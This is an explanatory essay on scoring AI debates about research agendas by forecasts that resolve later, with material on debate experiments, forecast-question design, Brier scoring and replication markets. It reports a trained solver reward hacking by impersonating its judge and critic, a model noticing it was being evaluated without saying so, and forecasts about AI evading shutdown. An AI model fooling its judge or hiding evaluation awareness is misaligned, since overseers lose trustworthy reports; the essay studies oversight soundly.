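# Scoring debates over research agendas on forecasts that resolve later

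## The proposal: score debaters on what later happens

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their work. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who could not settle the question alone decides which of them argued better. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model. Researchers have mostly tried the method on questions whose answers they already knew, such as mathematics problems. But AI laboratories also face questions with no known answer. One of the most expensive is which research agenda to pursue, since each agenda needs people, money and computing power.

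One proposal for such questions is to have the debaters forecast. Each assigns probabilities to research results that might arrive over the next year or so, and later earns a reward based on how close those probabilities came to what happened.

### Debate before a weaker judge

In much of AI training, a person, or a model standing in for one, rates a system's answers, and training pushes the system towards answers that earn high ratings. This works as long as the rater can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare training without such a rater to paying a physicist according to how good their answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and incorrect physics.

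Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed setting a second AI system against the first. In their simplest game, both debaters see a question, answer it and make short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and names the winner. The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so each has a reason to find the other's mistakes. The scheme rests on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Where this holds, a false statement gives the opponent a way to win, and the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither debater does better by changing strategy alone. The judge only has to see who is right about the small point that ends up deciding the argument, and does not have to know the answer to the original question.

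Whether real judges can do this has to be tested, and the early attempts went badly. In 2019 Barnes and colleagues, then a team at OpenAI, had people play the part of the AI systems. One debater defended the right answer to a tricky physics question and the other defended a wrong one. A typical question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. In free-form debates the dishonest debater could dodge a question, pretend not to understand it or, when pressed, claim to have meant something else. The team responded with stricter rules, including one that let a debater question several copies of the opponent that could not confer, so that an evasive claim would lead to inconsistent answers.

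The team wanted problems where "there is clearly one right answer" for anyone who understands them. It ran into trouble with several promising questions when it noticed a reasonable case for a different answer.

### What debate achieved in 2026

The strongest recent result comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which trained one of Google's Gemini models on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. The model wrote a solution as the solver and criticised it as the critic. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

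For comparison, they also trained the model without a critic, and the solver learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It began inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and was doing so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and held up as training continued. Training directly on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without a critic. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long text.

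Debate does not help every judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles. Adding a critic made the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones in three pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a standard measure, and made no difference in the other two. For debate to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge had to check the critic's objections rather than mostly summarise them, as happened where debate failed.

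Debate improved the accuracy of human judges more than that of AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The human judges were non-experts who answered questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and they were selected so that around half started with a false general belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% afterwards. A single adviser arguing for one answer produced no gain. Among the AI judges, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90%, while that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though the drop was not statistically significant.

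Debate can help modestly, under conditions that researchers are starting to identify, but all of these experiments used questions with known answers. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the results transfer to domains without verifiable answers, and they leave such "fuzzy" tasks to future work. Elasky and colleagues also treat this transfer as a hypothesis that their experiments did not test.

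### A choice with no answer key

Interpretability research, for example, studies what goes on inside a neural network, whose internal activity looks like long lists of numbers. Laboratories have faced a choice between spending the next year trying to fully explain how neural networks work and spending it on tools that translate this activity into text.

Anthropic's interpretability team worked mainly on the first agenda for years. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who monitor a model by reading its output may catch less. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues,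 2025) had reported a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind.

The translation agenda already has a working tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy turns a snapshot of the network's activity into a text description, and the other tries to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone, which it can do only if the text carries enough information. Using the tool in its pre-release audit of its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found cases where the model had worked out that it was being evaluated but did not say so.

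Supporters of full explanation also have new evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on reading networks directly because they misread their early evidence. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of a modern open model, Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the units had one main function. If that result holds up, the long-term agenda has become far more practical just as two large teams have moved away from it. Some other findings could support either side. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that single neurons help an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in a model, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on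 labelled examples.

In an ordinary debate between two AI debaters over research agendas, a judge reads the transcript and picks a winner, which receives the reward. On mathematics questions, Kenton and colleagues could compare the judge's verdicts with the true answers and see where they differed. Research agendas have no known true answers to compare against, so nobody could distinguish a debater that was right from one that had learned to flatter the judge's taste in research.

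Waiting a few weeks would not help much, because an agenda can take years to show its worth, and reviewers' ratings of research ideas can fall once somebody carries out the ideas. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI system, trained through debate, that helps a company's developers prioritise and design research directions. But they expect it to handle tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days, they exclude questions that involve value judgements, and they assume that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough. Choosing how a laboratory spends a year is a much bigger task, and deciding what the year should achieve is partly a value judgement.

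The judges may also be biased, because the people best qualified to follow a debate about interpretability are interpretability researchers, and they belong to one school or another. Someone who has spent a decade tracing circuits and someone who runs a monitoring team could read the same transcript and each come away more convinced of their own view. The experiment by Carro and colleagues gives some hope, because debate did move people away from false beliefs. But the judges who gained most had started with low confidence, and none of them were experts in the topic. Specialists who have built their careers on one answer may be harder to persuade.

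### The steps

The proposal leaves the debate in place and changes what earns the reward. It runs as follows.

1. Each debater names milestones for its agenda. A milestone is a stated research result that will either have happened or not by a stated date. Someone then writes each one up as a forecast question, with a deadline, a source for the answer and rules for unclear cases.
2. Both debaters put a probability on every question, including the questions that the opponent proposed. These are conditional forecasts: they count only if a stated condition holds, here that the laboratory funds the agenda in question.
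3. The debaters argue about the probabilities in front of the judge, who can press them on the questions where they are furthest apart.
4. The laboratory decides which agenda to fund.
5. Each question resolves, meaning that it gets its answer. The debaters' forecasts then receive a score, and the score feeds into their reward.

The table applies the first two steps to the interpretability question. One debater argues for translation tools and the other for full explanation. The milestones and probabilities are invented for illustration. Every question has a deadline of 31 December 2027.

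| Forecast question | Counts only if the laboratory funds | Translation debater | Full-explanation debater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does an auditing agent equipped with the translation tool find the planted behaviour in at least 8 of 10 deliberately misaligned models that are new to it? | Translation | 70% | 40% |
| 2. Does a monitor that reads translated activity catch an incident in a deployed model that a monitor of its written reasoning missed? | Translation | 55% | 30% |
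| 3. Can outside raters, using short written descriptions, predict what activates at least 95% of a random sample of neurons in a large open model? | Full explanation | 25% | 60% |
| 4. Do detectors built from single neurons match trained classifiers at spotting harmful text, on a benchmark chosen in advance? | Full explanation | 20% | 45% |

Each debater is more hopeful about its own agenda, but they now disagree about specific questions. On question 1, the translation debater can cite the results of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, whose tool helped auditing agents beat the baselines on a benchmark built around an intentionally misaligned model. The full-explanation debater can reply that the tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward descriptions that are faithful to what the network is doing, so success on one benchmark may not carry over to ten new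 models. On question 3, the full-explanation debater cites the 90% figure, and the translation debater answers that Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and grants that the number depends on where one sets the threshold for "one job". A judge from either school can follow these exchanges without first deciding what interpretability is for.

There is some evidence that narrowing a dispute in this way helps a weak judge. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had pairs of AI models work together to find the crux of their disagreement, the specific premise or step on which it depended, and let either model change its answer. Judges then reached 62.1% accuracy on expert-level exam questions, compared with 49.2% after standard debates. This setting was easier than a dispute over agendas, because at least one of the two models started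 with the correct answer in every test case and the models were cooperating. In the interpretability example, both agendas could disappoint, and the debaters are competing.

Numerical forecasts with dates also prevent some of the evasions that spoiled the early debates. A debater that calls translation tools "promising" can reinterpret the word later, whereas a 70% forecast on question 1 has a fixed meaning as long as the question is well written.

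The probabilities alone don't determine the decision in step 4, because they don't measure how much each outcome is worth. If the judge ends up believing the translation debater about questions 1 and 2 and the full-explanation debater about questions 3 and 4, the laboratory still has to decide whether catching one hidden incident is worth more than being able to describe 95% of a network's neurons.

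### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure is the Brier score. For one question, it is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for several questions is the average, and lower is better. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out, so an average above 0.25 is worse than having no opinion. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters expect to do best by stating the probability they really believe.

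Suppose the laboratory funds translation. By the deadline, the auditing agent has found the planted behaviour in nine of the ten models, so question 1 resolves yes. No monitor has caught an incident of the kind question 2 describes, so question 2 resolves no. The translation debater scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 on the first question and (0.55 − 0)² = 0.3025 on the second, an average of 0.196. The full-explanation debater scores (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36 and (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09, an average of 0.225. The translation debater wins narrowly, although its opponent was closer on question 2. If it had claimed 95% on that question to impress the judge, it would have scored 0.90 there and lost.

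Two questions are far too few to separate skill from luck. If the agent had found the behaviour in seven models instead of nine, the averages would have been 0.396 and 0.125, a clear win for the other side. A laboratory would need many questions, or many debates, before the scores were good evidence of a debater's skill. No one receives a score for questions 3 and 4, because the laboratory never funded the work they depend on.

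Raw scores can also be misleading when forecasters answer different questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 100 questions, half of them coin-tosses and half about rare events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin-tosses averages about 0.125. One with no insight into the rare events and a moderate edge on the coin-tosses appears better, because it averages about 0.1 and lower scores are better. A debater that could choose its own questions would therefore choose near-certainties and get an excellent score while knowing very little. This is why step 2 has both debaters answer every question. An easy milestone then gives neither much of an advantage, and the comparison depends mostly on the questions where they disagreed.

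### The nearest relatives

Nobody appears to have built or tested this protocol as a whole. It combines parts that people have developed separately: the debate game, writing questions that resolve, and forecast scoring.

Some versions of debate already use probabilities. Buhl and colleagues have in mind one called prover-estimator debate, in which one debater breaks its case into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability. This is meant to stop a debater from winning with an argument so tangled that neither side can find the flaw. The scheme still depends on sound human judgement, and its probabilities are for steps in an argument and aren't checked against later events.

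*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, a 2025 theory paper, also comes close. It studies which rule for naming a winner best serves a decision-maker who hears from two better-informed agents, each arguing for a different course of action and wanting only to win. Its example is a politician who consults two economists, both familiar with every recent minimum wage increase in every region. Two debaters competing over a laboratory's budget have the same motives. But the economists can cite what happened after past increases, while the most important evidence about next year's research does not exist yet.

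The most similar proposal is Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020), which involves two models and a person. The first model predicts what the person will think about a question at the end of the procedure. The second produces text meant to push the person's opinion as far as possible from that prediction. Over many rounds, the first model should learn to anticipate the arguments, until its prediction settles at the opinion that no further argument would shift. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies the idea to groups of language models. An automated market maker posts prices for propositions, the models trade according to their beliefs, and the prices settle at a level that reflects their collective belief.

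Both schemes, like the agenda proposal, reward a stated number instead of a winning speech. Hubinger's version scores that number against the person's final opinion, but a person can hear every argument and still be wrong, in which case the first model is rewarded for predicting the mistake. The agenda proposal scores it against a milestone, which resolves the same way whatever the judge thought of the debate. But milestones take longer to resolve. The auditing question in the example takes a year to produce a single yes or no, while the person's opinion is available at the end of each session, so a model can train on many rounds in a day.

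## Turning a disagreement about agendas into questions that resolve

In the interpretability example, the translation debater might open by claiming that full explanation will not scale. It argues that describing a network neuron by neuron works on small models, but that researchers will never catch up with the large ones. The claim may well be true, and a laboratory would like to know before it spends a year on the agenda. But no event during that year could settle the claim as worded, because "scale" has no fixed meaning and "never" has no deadline. The debaters first have to find a crux, and then someone has to write a question about it that leaves little to argue about later.

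### From a thesis to a crux

The judge can ask the debater what would make it give up a claim. For example, "full explanation will not scale" could mean that neurons in large models do too many jobs for a short description to fit them. It could also mean that good descriptions exist but take too many resources to produce, or that accurate descriptions of single neurons don't together explain what the whole network does. Each meaning leads to a different forecast question, so the debater has to choose one.

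Suppose the translation debater commits to the first meaning, and the full-explanation debater relies on Cammarata's preliminary audits, which point the other way. The crux is then whether outsiders with no stake in the matter could use short descriptions to predict what neurons respond to. If they could, the translation debater would lose its main reason for doubting the agenda, and if not, the full-explanation debater would lose its best evidence.

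*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay on drawing out experts' reasoning, says that people who disagree often think in different "primitives", the basic concepts they use to think about a subject. The translation debater may think in terms of incidents caught, and the opponent in terms of the share of the network that people understand. The essay suggests that each person forecast the questions in the other's model to see whether they disagree about the facts or about which facts matter.

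### From a crux to a forecast question

A first attempt at a question might be "Will there be major progress in explaining the neurons of large models by the end of 2027?" People could agree on every result and still dispute whether the progress was major. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same phrase, "major progress in interpretability", as its example of a prompt that nobody can resolve yet.

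A second attempt might be to ask whether a published paper will report, by 31 December 2027, that at least 95% of the neurons in a large open model are interpretable. This question has a number and a date, but it is still bad because it could resolve yes or no for the wrong reason. McCaslin and colleagues had their question writers imagine such cases. A team could describe neurons so loosely ("responds to English text") that nearly all of them pass, and the question would resolve yes. Or a team could succeed but keep the result private, and the question would resolve no.

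Question 3 in the earlier table avoids the first problem because outside raters have to make predictions from the descriptions. The full question might look like this, with invented thresholds.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Can outside raters, using descriptions of at most 30 words, predict what activates at least 95% of a random sample of neurons in a large open model? |
| Condition | The laboratory assigns at least ten researchers to full explanation throughout 2027. Otherwise the question is void. |
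| Model | An outside auditor chooses an open model with at least 30 billion parameters. |
| Test | The auditor draws 500 neurons at random. For each one, a rater reads the description and sorts 20 passages of text into those that activate the neuron strongly and those that don't. The neuron passes if the rater sorts at least 16 correctly. |
| Source and date | The auditor's count on 31 December 2027. At least 475 passes means yes. |
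| Unclear cases | The auditor replaces any neuron that never activates. If the research team submits no descriptions, the answer is no. If the auditor fails to run the test, the question is void. |

A rater who sorted the passages by tossing a coin would pass fewer than one neuron in a hundred, so empty descriptions no longer help. The rule about missing descriptions stops a team that has fallen behind from avoiding a "no" by submitting nothing. The threshold is 95% because at 50% both debaters might be almost sure of a yes, and a question with a near-certain answer reveals very little. McCaslin and colleagues adjusted thresholds for the same reason when an answer looked too certain.

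A question's wording can decide whether it is useful. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked people with opposing views of AI's dangers to look for cruxes. Both camps thought it important whether AI systems with different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. But learning whether there would be four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this by 2030 would not have changed the median member's view in either camp. One participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce. Another said the answer depended so heavily on who was judging that the forecast was "essentially meaningless".

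Even a detailed question can lead the two sides to imagine different events. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked whether evaluators would find AI models able to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being shut down. A yes might require only an AI that rents servers from several companies and restarts whenever one copy goes down, or it might require one that can break into secured computing clusters, which is much harder. A person who expects dangerous AI will probably imagine a yes that involves an alarming capability, while a person who doesn't will imagine one that barely meets the criteria. They may then seem to disagree about what a yes would mean when they are imagining different events.

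Asking a panel of experts to settle the answer adds another risk, because the forecast is then about what the panel will say. The Forecasting Research Institute, the group behind both of these studies, had this problem with its own expert panel on AI. It reported one result as a plain probability, but according to a correction in the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert had predicted that 23% of the panellists would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. That share could differ a lot from the chance of rapid progress.

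### Conditional trees

The crux in the interpretability example was easy to find because the example was built around it. McCaslin and colleagues tested a way to find cruxes by interviewing experts. Their method builds a conditional tree, which starts from an "ultimate question" that resolves too late to wait for, in this case whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. It then adds earlier events, each with an estimate of how much it would change the answer.

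The team interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, and 3 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. In about an hour, each interviewee:

1. gave a probability for the ultimate question;
2. brainstormed events that were at least 10% likely by an early date, usually 2030, and would raise that probability a lot;
3. picked the best event, or a combination, and gave a new probability for the ultimate question if it happened;
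4. repeated the exercise for later dates.

Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000. An in-house team wrote the resolution rules after the interviews. The team drafted several versions of each question and compared how well they kept the expert's meaning, how practical they would be to resolve and how much effort they would take to forecast.

This produced 75 questions, a few of them about the progress of particular research agendas. One expert's prompt, which was close to the running example, was that specific researchers, such as Chris Olah and Paul Christiano, conclude that current technology can't solve interpretability for the largest models. Another question combined a survey of the leaders of AI alignment organisations with a check on whether any of the named organisations had won a top paper prize at a major conference. Both depend partly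 on experts' opinions of an agenda, which suggests that its progress is hard to measure directly.

Eight superforecasters then rated a selection of the questions against ten popular ones from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving in 2030, the average question from the interviews was nine times as informative as the average platform question. For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but that difference was not statistically significant.

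The popular questions were easy to beat because nobody had written them to shed light on extinction. The best of them provided 0.28% of the information that a perfect question would, compared with 3.55% for the best interview question resolving by 2030. That interview question's score depended heavily on one rater's strong opinion, and the same eight superforecasters had helped choose most of the questions in a quick screening. The result still gives a laboratory a reason to ask its researchers what would change their minds before it borrows questions from a public platform. The method is expensive, though, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest using language models to help or holding shorter interviews that each produce only one or two questions.

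### Measuring the value of a question

"Informative" has a precise meaning in these studies. Let U be the ultimate question resolving yes and c the crux resolving yes. P(U|c) is the probability of U if the crux happens, and P(U|not c) is its probability if the crux doesn't. The value of information is the expected change in one person's belief:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c), P(U))

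KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. For a yes-or-no question, it is:

KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If p is the right probability, KL(p, q) is how much a forecaster should expect their score to improve by saying p instead of q, when the score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. The published figures use base-10 logarithms.

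Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%. This person thinks a crux has a 20% chance of happening. Their estimate of the risk would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not. These beliefs are consistent, since 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

The move from 25% to 6.2% has a KL of 0.0536, and the move to 29.7% has a KL of 0.0025. The value of information is therefore 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.0127. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.244 to the same person. The crux provides about 5% of that, roughly what the median participant on the worried side got from their best question.

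The formula gives a low score to questions about dramatic events that almost certainly won't happen. The sceptics in the study said two escalating disasters caused by AI would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to about 1.3%. But they gave such disasters less than a 1% chance by 2030, so they expected to learn very little from the question.

A question can inform both sides and still leave them as far apart as before. The value of discrimination measures how much closer two people expect to be once the crux resolves. If a and b are their probabilities for U, their disagreement is D = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a), and

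VOD = D now − [P(c) × D if yes + P(not c) × D if no]

Because the two people usually disagree about P(c) too, the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds. The result is positive if they expect to end up closer together and negative if they expect to move further apart.

### The best shared crux in "Roots of Disagreement"

Rosenberg and colleagues applied these measures to the disagreement about extinction risk from AI. As a follow-up to the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, they recruited 22 people, half sceptical of that risk and half concerned about it. For eight weeks in 2023 the participants read background material, argued online, met in pairs on video calls and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes.

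The discussions changed participants' estimates little. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six people in the concerned group who lowered their estimates, three cited how governments and the public were responding to AI that spring.

The best shared crux was the question, with a deadline at the end of 2030, about AI models that can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The study illustrates it with two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, whose result was the median among all pairs from opposite camps.

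| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the question a 15% chance of resolving yes and Yael gave it 31.5%, so the compromise was about 22%. With these numbers, D falls from 0.493 to an expected 0.466, a reduction of 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues express this as a gap that narrows from 22.7 points to 21.48. (Weighting the two gaps in the table directly gives about 21.7.)

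If the question resolved yes, Yael and Blake would disagree more, because Yael would become more worried and Blake's view would hardly change. They expect to converge only because a no is more likely, and a no would reassure Yael.

### Disputes with deeper causes

Most of the disagreement was about things that no event before 2030 would reveal. Both camps expected AI to outperform people at most economically valuable mental work by 2100, but their median dates for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future were 2045 and 2450. The concerned group gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics relied more on how quickly the world had changed in the past.

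Agenda disputes can have similar causes. A researcher may favour full explanation because they believe nobody can safely rely on an AI smarter than its overseers without understanding it completely. This belief concerns systems that don't exist yet, so a year of good results from auditing tools would do little to weaken it. A debater who holds it could lose on every question about translation and still recommend full explanation.

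Rosenberg and colleagues reply that near-term questions still show where the two sides disagree. The sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated, while the concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research. Rosenberg and colleagues also argue that a single question is unlikely to narrow a large disagreement by much, since people who had such a question would already disagree less.

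One of the study's own examples shows that this last argument is weaker than it sounds. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both think extinction is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Once they know whether the growth happened, almost all of their disagreement disappears.

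Some agenda disputes may look more like Alice and Bob than like Blake and Yael. In the running example, one debater gives question 3 a 25% chance and the other gives it 60%, but they might largely agree on what the laboratory should do if they knew the answer. The horizon is also shorter, since an agenda's value may become visible within a few years rather than by 2100. Nobody appears to have measured the value of discrimination for real agenda disputes, so the comparison with Alice and Bob is still a guess.

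Forecast questions that don't narrow a dispute can still help a laboratory see what kind of dispute it has. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, sorts the two sides' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Careful wording can settle a dispute over definitions, and a forecast question can test a factual or causal claim if the evidence will arrive in time. If the debaters give similar probabilities for every milestone and still recommend different agendas, they probably disagree about values or about the distant future. The laboratory's leaders then have to decide for themselves which agenda to pursue.

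Evidence doesn't always change minds, even when both sides helped design the test. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists who had worked on joint studies with their intellectual opponents. About 34% said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave answers like "it's complicated".

### Who picks the questions

Each debater will prefer questions that favour its side. The translation debater will propose tests similar to those its tool already passes, and its opponent will propose tests on which single neurons do well. Making both debaters answer every question removes most of the scoring advantage, but the choice of questions still influences the judge. If seven of nine milestones are about catching hidden behaviour, the judge starts to see that as the purpose of interpretability.

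The simplest remedy is for the debaters to take turns adding questions to the list. The list then covers what each side is unsure about, which matters because the two camps in *Roots of Disagreement* had almost no overlap among their most informative questions. But a debater can also use its turn to add a question with a favourable referee. In that study, a panel chosen by the concerned side would have decided whether anyone had found a theoretical solution to the alignment problem. A yes from that panel would have cut the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 2% and left the median sceptic's unchanged. A question about AI regulation had a fairer rule because each camp would nominate half of the panel that settled any ambiguity.

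A neutral writer, possibly a language model, could draft all the questions instead. *The promise of conditional forecasting* reports a small contest in which a model fine-tuned to write cruxes competed with people at a forecasting event. The judges, who did not know which cruxes came from the model, found its cruxes more informative on average. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues also used AI in a dispute between rival scientists, described in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*.

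A neutral question writer may still misjudge what matters to each side. McCaslin and colleagues asked five people who knew the concerned experts well to choose questions on their behalf, and the experts did not find those questions more informative than the others. A writer may also settle for any question both sides can answer. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a study from a joint project by supporters of rival theories of consciousness, warns that requiring a prediction from every theory can lead researchers to test peripheral claims.

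The third option is to collect many candidates and keep those with the highest value of information. This weeds out near-certainties, such as whether the translation tool will find the planted behaviour in at least one model out of ten. But the ranking relies on people guessing accurately how they would react. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the concerned group twice about the two escalating disasters. The median estimated probability of catastrophe if the disasters happened was 37% when participants spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour, so an event that had seemed alarming now seemed reassuring. With only 11 people in each camp, many of the study's rankings could also have been due to chance.

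Debaters that earn rewards would have a further reason to misstate these numbers. A debater could push a flattering question up the list by saying that the answer would change its mind completely, and nobody could check whether that was true. The judge has less reason to exaggerate, and the questions are meant to inform the judge. A laboratory could therefore let the debaters take turns proposing cruxes, have a neutral writer add the resolution rules, and rank the resulting questions by how much the judge expects to learn from each. It could also reserve a few places on the list for each side, so that a judge who already leans towards translation can't remove every question about full explanation.

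## What replication markets and the DARPA SCORE program showed

Even a well-written forecast question helps a laboratory only if someone can answer it better than chance. The largest body of evidence on whether people can forecast research results comes from replications, in which researchers repeat a published study with new data to see whether they get the same finding. About half of these attempts fail in psychology, economics and related fields, so the outcome is uncertain beforehand, and it is often known within months.

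### Betting on scientific claims

In *Could gambling save science?* (1995), the economist Robin Hanson complained that academic institutions tend to reward popularity over being right. He proposed a market where scientists bet on disputed questions. In an early version of the argument, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Gambling on Science* (2005), academics would have to back their claims with at least token bets, statistics would record how well each of them did, and the public would treat the going odds as the current academic consensus. AI debaters would face much the same requirement under the debate proposal. Hanson also thought markets would let patrons choose which questions to have researched without choosing the people or the methods.

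In 2004 the bookmaker Ladbrokes and the magazine *New Scientist* offered odds on five scientific breakthroughs happening by 2010. Five bets that take six years to pay out are too few and too slow to measure forecasting skill.

Replications offered more questions and faster answers. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015) quotes an account of how the first experiment began. The economist Anna Dreber was in a bar, discussing a psychology finding she thought was cute but unlikely to be true, when Thomas Pfeiffer brought up Hanson's paper. A large project was already repeating dozens of published psychology studies, and the group set up markets on the results.

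### How a replication market works

The organisers choose a claim, usually one key finding from a paper, and set the criterion for a successful replication. In most projects a replication succeeds if it finds an effect in the same direction as the original with a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least that strong if there were no real effect, so a lower value is stronger evidence of an effect.

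Traders then buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the replication succeeds and nothing if it fails. Someone who thinks success is 60% likely values the contract at 60 cents. If the price is 40 cents, they expect to gain 20 cents on each contract, and their buying pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the price is too high sells, which pushes it down. Trading closes after about two weeks, and the final price serves as the group's estimate of the probability of success. The contracts pay out once the replication is complete.

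With only a few dozen traders, a buyer might wait a long time for a seller. Organisers therefore use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and sets the price by a formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule. If traders have bought y contracts on success and n contracts on failure, the price of a success contract is:

price = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

The constant b controls how quickly the price moves. With b = 20, the price starts at 50 cents and reaches about 60 cents once traders have bought eight more contracts on success than on failure.

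### The first markets

In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues ran markets on whether 44 psychology studies would replicate, in two rounds with 47 and 45 active traders. All were psychology researchers, from graduate students to professors. Each received $100 to trade with, and nobody could bet on a replication they were helping to carry out.

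The replication teams finished 41 of the studies in time, and only 16 replicated. If a final price above 50 cents counts as a forecast of success, the markets predicted 29 of the 41 results correctly, or 71%. In a survey before the market opened, the traders' average answer was right 58% of the time. Giving more weight to traders who rated themselves as experts on a study's topic lowered that to 50%, which is a reason for laboratories to be cautious about relying on specialists' confidence in themselves.

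Dreber and colleagues also worked backwards from the prices to the probability that each hypothesis was true. A replication can succeed because the hypothesis is true and the study detects the effect, or because of a false positive. The price is therefore roughly:

price ≈ P(true) × power + (1 − P(true)) × false positive rate

Power is the chance that the replication detects a real effect. Solving for P(true) gives the probability after the original study, and removing that study's evidence with Bayes' rule gives the probability before it. The median hypothesis had a 9% chance of being true before anyone tested it, 56% after the original study and 98% after a successful replication. The 9% figure is the closest these markets came to a forecast about new research, but the traders had all seen the published result, so nobody knows whether they could have picked out the true hypotheses in advance.

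### The pooled evidence from 103 findings

Three more replication projects ran similar markets. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined the data from all four projects, covering 103 findings and more than 15,000 trades and survey answers.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Average final price | Markets right | Surveys right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 40 | 38% | 56 cents | 70% | 58% |
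| Experimental Economics Replication Project | 18 | 61% | 75 cents | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 64 cents | 75% | 67% |
| Social Science Replication Project | 21 | 62% | 63 cents | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 63 cents | 73% | 66% |

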